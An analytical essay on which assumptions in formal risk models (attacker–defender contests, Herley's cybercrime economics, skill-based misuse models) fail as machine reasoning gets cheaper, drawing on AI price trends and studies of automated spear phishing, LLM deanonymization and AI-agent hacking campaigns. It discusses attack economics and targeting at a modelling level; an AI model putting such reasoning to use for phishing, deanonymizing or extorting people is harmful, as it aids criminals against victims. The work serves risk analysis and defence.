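# Assumptions in formal AI risk models that fail when reasoning becomes cheap

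## What gets cheaper when machines reason, and how to test a model for it

Formal risk models describe a conflict, a crime or an inspection with a few quantities and a rule for how each side chooses. Governments, companies and researchers use them for dangers they cannot study by experiment, to work out such things as how much a defender should spend, how often an inspector should visit, and when two states will fight although a bargain was available. Most of these models are older than capable AI systems, and many assume that thinking is expensive, which their makers had no reason to state. For example, attackers cannot study every victim because that takes hours of skilled work, and inspectors take samples because reading everything would take years. Machines now do a growing share of such work at falling prices, so each model is worth checking to see whether its conclusion depends on thinking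 being expensive, and how the conclusion would change if thinking cost almost nothing.

The cost of cognition is the price of getting a given reasoning task done to a given quality, by a person or a machine. A translation that is cheaper but worse therefore doesn't count as a fall in price. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) describes how digital technology first lowered the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) of storing and processing information, then of running business processes, then of communication and coordination, and since the 2020s of "cognitive synthesis". The scheme is rather tidy and includes no measurements, but it identifies the right quantity, the price of one more piece of reasoning.

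### What the cost of cognition leaves out

Human attention, the hours people can spend reading, judging and deciding, does not grow when machine reasoning gets cheaper. An AI system may write a hundred security reports for the old price of one, but the person who has to approve them still has a single working day, so human review can become the limit on oversight. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) includes this limit in a model of how companies coordinate, which adds up three costs: integration (making components work together), verification (checking that the results are right) and governance. If each of 20 components needs its own link to every other, someone has to maintain 190 links. If AI agents connect through one shared standard, 20 are enough. The outcome then depends on whether the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of providers who work on it.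 Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, and their favourable case requires tests that companies can reuse from one task to the next. Even if that case does not hold, verification and governance determine the total cost once integration costs approach zero.

Total spending on computing is the price of a task multiplied by the number of times people run it. If the price falls 13-fold and buyers run the task 20 times as often, their bill rises by about half. One issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, listed both plummeting AI prices and OpenAI's soaring internal spending on AI coding (Stewart, 2026). A growing bill is therefore poor evidence that reasoning has become more expensive. An attacker or inspector deciding whether to make one more attempt considers the price per task.

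The definition also excludes physical inputs. Reasoning can produce a recipe for a chemical, but making the chemical still takes ingredients, equipment and days of waiting. A programming assistant may write a fix in a minute that a hospital needs weeks to install. Machine reasoning itself runs on chips and electricity, so its price stays above zero and calling it "free" is always an approximation.

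The last confusion is with computational hardness, the number of steps a problem requires. Cheap reasoning does not by itself make an exponentially hard problem easy: if each added variable doubles the number of steps, a thousandfold fall in the price of a step pays for only about ten more variables. Cheap reasoning can, however, help find a method that takes fewer steps. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method of solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's version with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The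 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm does not improve on the best methods for the travelling-salesman problem, which still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities. P versus NP, the question whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, also remains open.

### How fast the price is falling

Measuring the cost of cognition requires holding performance constant, usually by picking a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. In 2025, Epoch AI did this on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. For GPT-4's original score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the trend was a 40-fold fall a year. That score cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in December 2024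 a small model surpassed it at $0.12 per million. The steepest falls all came in the most recent year of data, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

A price per token can mislead because a newer model may write many more tokens before it answers, so the group's 2026 estimate uses the cost per question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Early in 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The 13-fold average is a poor guide to any one task in any one year, because the rate varies. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline also slows as a given level of performance ages,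 from 66% a quarter at first to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost hardly moved between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's report on the research, *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026).

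Other estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. They found a considerable fall on GPQA Diamond, but their results were inconclusive for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs that is closer to the work relevant to risk models. Zhu's estimate in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) is much lower. Its index, which covers text and code models across the whole market, shows the price per token at constant quality falling by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last seven of those months. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

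The figures of 40% a year and 13-fold a year differ mostly because they measure different things. Zhu averages over everything on sale, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest route to a given score. Zhu's per-task series covers only 14 of the 87 models on that route and, as Zhu acknowledges, cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure. The cheapest route seems the better measure for a risk model, since an attacker or an inspector can choose which model to use. But Zhu's audit casts doubt on every rate based on benchmarks. On six of the nine benchmarks it could check for this, the results were consistent with newer models having seen the questions during training. To the extent that they had, some cheap models match an older model's score without matching its ability, and the cost of cognition has fallen by less than these rates imply.

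The strongest systems are still expensive to run at their best. Reasoning models tend to do better the more a user spends on letting them think, as the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out, so the best available result is usually an expensive one. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose while the price of a fixed score fell. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares the running costs of agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, with the time a person would need. By Ord's figures for models of 2025, GPT-5 cost about 13 dollars per hour of human work replaced on 45-minute tasks and about 120 dollars on two-hour tasks. On tasks at the limit of its range, OpenAI's o3 cost 350 dollars an hour, more than a human professional, and failed half the time. Critics reply that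 across successive frontier models, the cost at the task length each completes half the time has not risen relative to the cost of human labour. They add that among the tasks models do complete, longer ones cost no more relative to human labour than shorter ones. But even if that ratio is constant, the total cost still grows in proportion to the length of the task.

Reasoning is therefore "near-free" only for a fixed task, usually some time after a machine first managed it, and not for tasks at the frontier. A model of a rich state's most ambitious operation and a model of a petty fraudster's thousandth email should use different costs of cognition, even in the same month.

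### Models, equilibria and where the cost hides

A formal model of this kind lists the players, the actions open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of actions. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Modellers treat it as the prediction because any other outcome would give at least one player a reason to change its action.

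Sometimes no combination of definite actions has this property. Suppose a guard can watch one of two storerooms, one with goods worth 300 dollars and the other with goods worth 100, and a thief gets whatever the chosen room holds if the guard is in the other. If the guard always watched the rich room, the thief would go to the poor one, the guard would then follow, and so on without end. The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises at odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. The guard watches the rich room three nights in four, so the thief can expect 75 dollars from either room. The thief tries the rich room only one night in four, so the guard expects to lose 75 dollars watching either room.

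Now suppose that planning a raid on the rich room costs the thief 100 dollars. The guard then needs to watch that room only half the time to keep the thief indifferent. The thief still raids it one time in four, because that probability depends on the guard's losses, which haven't changed. If planning becomes free again, the guard goes back to watching the rich room three nights in four, while the thief behaves exactly as before. People tend to expect the opposite, which is a good reason to solve a model again rather than guess how its results will change.

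The planning cost in this example is an explicit parameter, so a reader can see it and lower it. A model can also depend on the cost of cognition through a quantity that the modeller held fixed. For example, it is reasonable to assume one thief with a given level of skill while planning is scarce and expensive. When anyone can buy a plan, the number of thieves and their skill should depend on its price, and the model needs another equation for that relationship.

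The effort that reasoning takes is hardest to notice when it has kept an action out of a model. Lawyers in a dispute over ten million pages read a sample, because reading every page at a minute each would take one person more than 80 working years. A modeller would naturally let the lawyers choose only between larger and smaller samples. Changing the numbers in that model can't introduce the option of reading everything, so the modeller has to add it by hand. Once it is added, the old equilibrium may no longer hold, even if every original payoff is still correct.

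### The limit test

The limit test is to solve a model again as its cost of cognition goes to zero, first for both sides and then for only one. The costs of human attention, physical inputs and anything else machines do not supply stay the same. Any quantity the model held fixed because thinking was costly must become a variable, and any action it left out for that reason must be added.

The simplest case to work through is a contest, in which two sides spend effort to win one prize. A contest success function is a formula that turns their efforts into each side's chance of winning. In the most common version, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort. The race between attackers and defenders to find software flaws is roughly such a contest, with searching as the effort.

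Let the prize be worth V to either side. The attacker buys x units of effort at a cost of cA each, and the defender buys y units at cD each. The attacker's expected profit is

V · x/(x + y) − cA · x

and the defender's has the same form with the roles exchanged. Each side keeps adding effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which for the attacker means V · y/(x + y)² = cA and for the defender V · x/(x + y)² = cD. Dividing the first condition by the second gives cA · x = cD · y. In equilibrium, then, the two sides spend the same amount of money however different their costs are. The attacker's chance of winning comes out as cD/(cA + cD), and each side's spending as V · cA · cD/(cA + cD)². For a prize of 40,000 dollars the numbers are these:

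| Cost per unit, attacker and defender | Units of effort, attacker and defender | Spending by each side | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 and 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 and 50 | 769 and 15 | 769 | 98% |

Cut both costs a hundredfold and both efforts rise a hundredfold, while the odds and the money spent stay where they were. Each side puts its whole saving into more effort, and the two increases cancel. The attacker's chance is a ratio result, a conclusion that depends only on how the two sides' costs compare, so it survives when both fall in proportion. Here the dispute over the price data loses its importance. A hundredfold fall takes a little under two years at the rate that Roodman and Bye report and about nine years at Zhu's, but the odds are even on either schedule. (At a cost of exactly zero the contest has no solution,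 because each side would always want more effort. That is the reason for taking a limit.)

In the third row, the attacker's cost falls from 100 to 1 and the defender's falls only to 50. The attacker's chance of winning rises from 50% to 98%. Each unit of effort costs the defender half as much as before, but the defender buys only 15 units instead of 100, because buying more against an opponent whose effort costs so little would cost more than it gained. Each side's spending falls by more than 90%, which someone looking only at budgets might mistake for a decline in conflict. As the attacker's cost approaches zero with the defender's held at 50, the attacker's chance of winning approaches 100% and both sides' spending approaches zero.

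Even if both sides can buy the same AI systems, their costs may fall unevenly. One reason is that a unit of defence may require more inputs that machines do not supply. Suppose the attacker spends all of its 100 dollars on reasoning, while the defender spends half of its 100 dollars on reasoning and half on staff who test and install repairs. If the price of reasoning falls a hundredfold for both, the attacker pays 1 dollar and the defender pays 50.50, which almost exactly matches the third row. A ratio result holds only if the full cost of effort falls in the same proportion on both sides, and an equal fall in the price of machine reasoning does not guarantee that.

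The 98% figure also depends partly on the raffle-ticket formula, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. If chances depend instead on the square roots of the efforts, so that additional effort counts for less, the attacker's chance is 88% at the same pair of costs.

Suppose the defender in the contest also has some built-in protection, such as a wall or a safe default setting, that counts as 500 units of effort and costs nothing to maintain. If each unit of effort costs either side 100 dollars, the attacker's first unit raises its chance of winning the 40,000-dollar prize by at most 1 in 500. That is worth at most 80 dollars, less than the unit costs, so the attacker stays out. If each unit costs 1 dollar, the attacker buys 10,000 units, the defender adds 9,500 to its built-in 500, and the attacker wins half the time. The outcome changes from no attack to an even fight,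 although the two sides' costs are equal in both cases. This is a level result, a conclusion that depends on how large the costs are, so it can change even when both sides' costs fall in proportion.

The number of contestants can work the same way. In the original contest, each of N equal rivals keeps V/N² after paying for its effort. If a newcomer must first spend 10,000 dollars on training, a prize of 40,000 dollars can support two contestants. If an AI system cuts the cost of training to 100 dollars, the same prize can support twenty. A test that lowered the cost of effort but kept the number of contestants at two would show no change.

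## Attackers who could not afford to study their victims

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet. Many of them neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction came to harm each year. Security textbooks taught that an intruder will use the easiest way in, so one weak point is enough, which implied that criminals should have robbed almost every careless user. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in a series of papers that robbing most of these people would have cost more than it brought in.

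Herley notes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even if there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, each would face a thousand users. The textbook picture of one determined attacker and one defender therefore can't describe most people's situation. To reach a large population, an attacker needs a scalable attack, one whose total cost rises much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Spam is the standard example, since a message to two million addresses costs hardly more than a message to one million. A non-scalable attack requires work on each target, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Herley's examples include looking up where someone went to school to answer a security question, and spear phishing, the sending of a fraudulent message tailored to its recipient. His earlier paper *The Plight of the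 Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concluded that only a tiny fraction of users ever see such attacks, because the attacker has to make up for the lost reach by finding unusually valuable victims.

### The profit condition

A criminal who wants money will keep up an attack only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attempt and C is the average cost. The gain is an average over all attempts, failures included. The cost covers finding victims and turning access into money as well as breaking in.

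*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and Dinei Florêncio, applies the condition to people who protect a bank account with their dog's name. An attacker who knows the name can occasionally get into an account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Suppose each name takes $10 worth of time to find, and one name in 10,000 leads to $2,000. A million names would then cost $10 million to find and bring in $200,000. The users are still careless, and an attacker who targeted only one of them might well succeed.

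Choosing targets well could rescue such a scheme. Let d be the share of profitable victims in the population, meaning people on whom the attack would work and whose money the attacker could actually extract. Let T be the success rate needed to break even, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. The attacker can't see who is profitable, but can see traits such as occupation or postcode. If a share p of profitable victims and a share q of everyone else have some trait, then by Bayes' theorem the proportion of profitable victims among people with the trait is

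d · p / (d · p + (1 − d) · q)

When profitable victims are rare even among people with the trait, this is close to d · p/q. The attacker needs it to be at least T, so the targeting condition is

p/q ≥ T/d

The trait must be at least T/d times as common among profitable victims as among other people. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, so the factor is 500. An attacker who gains $2,000 per success and spends $100 per attempt would need that success rate. If the cost falls to $1, the attacker needs only one success in 2,000 attempts and the factor is 5. At 20 cents the factor is 1, and everyone is worth attacking because even an attempt on a person picked at random covers its cost on average.

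A factor of 500 is very hard to reach. Herley points out that mammograms, after decades of work and millions of examples, give a positive result about 14.5 times as often for women who have cancer as for women who don't. An attacker can always raise the ratio by pursuing only people who are almost certain to be profitable, but will then miss most of the profitable victims. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* considers an attacker who, given one profitable and one unprofitable person, can tell which is which 90% of the time. The results below assume that this attacker maximises profit in a population of a million, with 100 profitable victims worth 2,000 dollars each.

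| Cost per attempt | Factor T/d | People attacked | Profitable victims attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | 7 | about 0.5 |
| $1 | 5 | 36,000 | 51 |
| $0.20 | 1 | 182,000 | 82 |
| $0.01 | 0.05 | 772,000 | 99 |

If each attack costs 100 dollars, the attacker would have to screen two million people to find one victim. At 20 cents, attacking everyone would break even, but leaving out the unlikely prospects would still be more profitable. At one cent, the attacker has little reason to leave anyone out. These figures assume the attacker is equally skilled at choosing targets at every cost.

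Herley assumes that gathering the observable traits used to choose victims costs little compared with the attack. This makes reconnaissance, the work of learning about a target before acting, a minor expense at that stage. The cost of the attack itself protects people, and it includes any research the attack depends on, such as finding the dog's name. If that cost, C, is zero, the profit condition "represents no constraint at all", and users must again defend against everything. Herley considers this case unrealistic and calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". He argues that if attacks were free, spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

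The same model explains why some fraudsters tell such implausible stories. Everyone who answers a letter about a West African fortune takes up hours of the fraudster's time, and most would see through the scheme before paying. An absurd letter puts sceptics off before they reply. If a machine can carry on the conversation for pennies, a sceptic's reply wastes almost nothing, and the fraudster does better with a believable letter that draws more replies. People who have learned to recognise fraud by its absurdity could then no longer rely on that sign.

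### The price of a tailored attack

Figures for C now come from phishing experiments. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 101 people recruited around universities each received one of four kinds of email. An ordinary phishing message got 12% of its recipients to click on a link. Messages by human experts got 54%, as did messages that software had researched and written for each recipient without human help. Human editing of the automated messages raised the rate only to 56%. When the researchers did the software's work by hand for four targets, it took them 34 minutes per person, while the software did it for about four cents.

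In one economic model of phishing, automation can turn a loss into a profit. A successful fraud is worth 136 dollars and 2.35% of clicks lead to one, so an email written by an expert brings in about 1.73 dollars on average. Writing it takes half an hour, which costs 17.28 dollars at the average American wage and 2.74 dollars at the average Russian wage, so the email loses money in either country. An automated email brings in about as much for five cents in fixed costs and a minute of the operator's time. Building the software costs an estimated 16,120 dollars, which an operator at the Russian wage recovers after about 10,000 targets.

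The 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing, because no credible figure for fraud exists. The model also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. The team acknowledges that its profit estimates are therefore probably too high. The same applies to the headline figure of up to 50 times greater profitability, which Heiding and colleagues repeat in the 2026 journal version. Still, at the American wage, the omitted work would have to take about two and a half hours per successful fraud to overturn the result.

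Click rates were lower in a field experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Of those who received an email personalised by a language model, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic emails. The rate was 24.2% for emails tailored by people, although only 99 recipients got one. Much of the gap between 10% and Heiding's 54% is probably because these participants had just received training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious, while Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing. The experiment also used only freely available models running on a single graphics processor.

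On these figures, people still write more effective phishing emails, but each click costs far more. The human writers needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails, or half an hour per click. The automated emails cost less than three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. Even at the Russian wage, a click on a human-written email costs roughly nine times as much. More research did not make the automated emails more persuasive. People with a large public profile clicked less often than people with a small one, and Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and lost the concrete details. Writing is also the cheaper part of the job. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that generating one email tailored to a person's social media posts costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

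Each of these emails still needs its own research, so the running cost doubles when the number of targets doubles, which alone would make the attack non-scalable by Herley's definition. But with Heiding's figures for development and fixed costs, going from 5,000 targets to 10,000 raises the total cost only from $16,370 to $16,620. Over that range the attack is scalable in practice, and Herley's two classes no longer separate attacks that threaten everyone from those that threaten only the rich and prominent.

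People who write under a pseudonym relied on a similar protection. A skilled investigator could often identify them, but that took hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested how far the protection still holds. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what was left. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost 1 to 4 dollars, so a correct identification cost roughly 1.50 to 6 dollars.

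These users had never tried to hide, and the team expects most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify. Results in its larger tests varied widely. In one, the system had to find the accounts belonging to 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 candidates. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of them, while an older method designed for structured data such as film ratings found 0.1%. At the same precision, the system matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums. It did much better when people had written more. With 90% of its answers right, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

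Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use the same clues a human investigator would, at a lower cost. At 1 to 4 dollars an attempt, and with the gain and share of profitable victims used above, the targeting factor is between 5 and 20, so a blackmailer would still have to choose targets with some care. A stalker with one person in mind doesn't need to average over a million others, and an investigation that once took hours of skilled work now costs him a few dollars.

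Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, extend the argument to what criminals do after a break-in. Attackers used to choose between putting a great deal of effort into one rich target and giving millions of victims the same crude treatment. Ransomware takes the crude approach, locking every victim's files and demanding payment to unlock them. A model that can read the files might find something a particular victim would pay much more to keep private. The team tested this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which have long been public. Without being told what to look for, a model correctly found that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Criminals can also tolerate unreliable models for this purpose, because if a tenth of the attempts fail when the model invents something, they lose only a tenth of the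 proceeds.

In May 2025, most of this was too expensive to be worthwhile. Running the model that found the affair over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. In another test, using a model to search for security flaws in 200 browser extensions cost $270. Each extension had fewer than 1,000 users, and human attackers rarely examine such software. People confirmed 19 of the 54 flaws the model reported, including three severe ones. The team judged this unprofitable because companies with millions of users pay about $500 on average for a report of a comparable flaw. If the price of such a search fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found on their benchmarks, it would be about $4.50 by the end of 2026. The rate for this task may have been quite different, but the sums that made these attacks unattractive in 2025 were already small.

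### Organisations that nobody bothered to attack

Companies, like careless individuals, have escaped attack because criminals lacked the time to get to them. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the two criminals who broke into Uber in 2016. They had more than 100,000 working logins for various organisations' private code and worked through the organisations in order of website popularity. They had used two of the logins by the time they were arrested.

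Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organisations have relied on this sort of luck when setting their budgets. In a British government survey they cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. These figures suggest that managers expect either no attack or little damage from one, and Murphy and Stone concede that this has been roughly correct for most firms. In game-theoretic terms, low spending was a reasonable response to attackers who rarely attacked.

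Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks more frequent because it takes over steps that used to need a human operator, lets untrained people attempt attacks, and removes the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify culprits. Firms that are slow to install patches are especially exposed. This is a forecast, and it depends on criminals getting hold of models that will carry out their requests. Murphy and Stone also expect firms to increase spending mostly after suffering substantial damage, so defences may stay at the old level for some time after the reason for it has gone.

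Reports from autumn 2026 support the point about cost. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) reports that the hacker's AI agents had tried over 1,200 sites since 25 September, at a total cost of about 5,000 dollars in AI model use. This works out to a little over 4 dollars per site and about 50 dollars per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts, as the profit condition requires. Sanabria adds that about 90% of attempts failed and that the successful ones mostly exploited basic security mistakes. The operators whose activity researchers observed were hardly experts, since they had left their own control panels open to the internet.

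The campaign did not show impressive machine skill. A human specialist who failed nine times out of ten would have gone out of business, but at 4 dollars an attempt, the failures hardly matter. The known victims do not quite fit Murphy and Stone's picture of obscure firms, since they include the farm machinery maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Another campaign's targets were not obscure either. Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on attacks against at least nine major South Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike traced them to one 26-year-old amateur, who allegedly used several AI models.

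### From access to money

Breaking in is only part of an attacker's work. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reported that Reuters could not determine whether the break-ins in the campaign against the 1,200 sites had led to data theft. The man suspected of attacking the Korean banks allegedly still had to ask a chatbot for help selling what he had taken.

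Herley regards this step as the harder one. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief needs money mules, who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Mules often don't know they are part of a fraud, and each can be used for one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, limits the business, which helps explain why stolen logins sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account. An attack can also cause far more damage than it earns when no banks are involved. According to Murphy and Stone, WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017, caused losses of more than 4 billion dollars, while the victims paid only about 250,000 dollars in ransom.

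Machine reasoning makes some of this work cheaper, such as writing the recruiting messages and conducting the long conversations that fraud requires. But it does not give a mule a second clean bank account or make a bank's transfers irreversible. Suppose a gang can reach 100 profitable victims but can launder the proceeds from only 30 a month. If attacks cost nothing, the gang could try everyone, but it would still rob only 30 a month. It would probably use what it learned to pick the richest, so the average loss could rise even if the number of thefts did not.

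This limit protects bank accounts better than it protects people from extortion, where the victims send the money themselves. Carlini and colleagues note that Bitcoin had already changed the economics of crime by making illicit transfers easier. Some thefts need no transfer. Forlini reports that attackers who broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, in October 2026 spent the users' money, as much as 1,700 dollars in some cases.

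Competition among criminals also survives, but it limits their profits more than it protects their victims. If a population of one million includes 100 profitable victims worth 2,000 dollars each, attackers can take 200,000 dollars in total. A single attacker can afford to try everyone at up to 20 cents an attempt. If ten equally good attackers try everyone and each victim can lose the money only once, each attacker can expect 20,000 dollars and breaks even at 2 cents an attempt. At a cost of 1 cent, twenty attackers can break even. They make no profit, but everyone faces twenty attempts and the same 100 people lose their money.

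The analysis so far has left out defenders, who can also use cheap reasoning, for example to read incoming mail. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is too small to show how often it would block ordinary mail. The commercial filter at the university where Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. If everyone had a filter that caught 97.25% of attempts, the share of profitable victims would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 364,000, and attacking everyone would be profitable only if each attempt cost less than about half a cent, instead of 20 cents. A 36-fold fall in the attacker's cost would cancel this large improvement. If costs fall 13-fold a year, that would take less than a year and a half unless the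 filters improve in the meantime. Herley's conclusion therefore depends on the level of an attempt's cost relative to what a victim is worth.

One defence that Herley discusses is to create decoys, such as bank accounts that exist only to waste an attacker's effort. Decoys lose most of their value when that effort costs nothing, although they might still help by revealing the attacker. Herley also discusses a small charge on each message, an old proposal against spam. Because the charge is paid in money, cheaper reasoning does not weaken it. With the numbers used here, it would have to exceed 20 cents per message to make attacking everyone unprofitable, and honest senders would have to pay it too.

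## Models that hold the number and skill of attackers fixed

The criminals in Herley's model know how to carry out their attacks and lack only the time to study each victim. Many more people would fail at the attack itself, and anyone who estimates the risk of misuse has to decide what these people could manage with a capable AI system. The usual method is to sort potential attackers into classes by skill, multiply four numbers for each class, and add up the results:

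expected damage per year = sum over classes of N · a · p · D

N is the number of people in the class, a is the number of attempts each makes per year, p is the chance an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. Suppose there are three classes and everyone makes one attempt a year.

| Class | People | Chance of success | Successes | Successes if novices reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
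| Novices | 100,000 | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Intermediates | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| Experts | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | | 70 | 1,070 |

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from having an AI system. With 100,000 novices and 100 experts, raising the novices' chance by one percentage point adds 1,000 expected successes, while doubling the experts' chance from 20% to 40% adds only 20. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes uplift for both groups in biological design, where AI agents let experts test far more designs and let a wider range of people use the design tools.

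Which effect matters more depends on D. If an expert's success does 100 times as much damage as anyone else's, the total starts at 2,050 units. Helping the novices then adds 1,000 units, and helping the experts adds 2,000. Forecasters should therefore focus mostly on novices when estimating the number of incidents, but may need to focus on experts when estimating the risk of catastrophes.

This calculation holds skill fixed in two places. The chance p is set for each class, so it stays at 0% for novices until someone changes it by hand. N counts the people who already have a given level of training, which made sense when moving up a class took years. A class with a zero in its row adds nothing to the total, so analysts tend to leave it out.

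### How published models treat skill

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model biological misuse as a chain of steps that an actor must complete in full. Each actor has some amount of "power", and the chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The number of actors follows a power law, with very many weak actors and few powerful ones. Sandberg and Nelson find that a powerful actor is still the likely culprit in any actual event, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely source when there are fewer steps.

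A simplified version shows why. It has a million weak actors, each with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and a thousand strong actors, each with an 80% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 262 |
| 4 | 100 | 410 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 640 |

A step that everyone is certain to complete can be left out of the calculation. If an AI system makes three of the six steps trivial for all users, the example moves from the first row to the third, and the weak actors' share of the successes rises from negligible to about two thirds. The advice to watch mainly the powerful therefore depends on how many steps are difficult. However, the model takes the number of actors at each level of power as an input, so it cannot show people gaining power or joining in because the work has become easier.

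Models from the research organisation SaferAI let the number of attackers change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of cybercrime, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The models use the four factors above and break the chance of success down into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. A baseline describes attackers who get little or no benefit from AI. Experts then estimate each factor's value if attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark.

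Nine of the 43 specialists whom the team approached made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other eight scenarios while playing five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts disagreed with one another most about these quantities. The estimated increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. The number of attackers is therefore one of the least certain parts of the estimate, even though the model allows it to vary.

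With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the risk from amateur phishing rose the most. Estimated risk fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges around its estimates. No single factor was the main cause of the increase across scenarios. The team calls the figures illustrative and advises against basing decisions on them.

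The choice of scenarios also reflects what attackers could do without AI, because the team dropped combinations it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. The team acknowledges that if a type of attack doesn't happen yet, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any relative increase leaves it at zero. This applies to the novices' row in the first table, which had the largest change.

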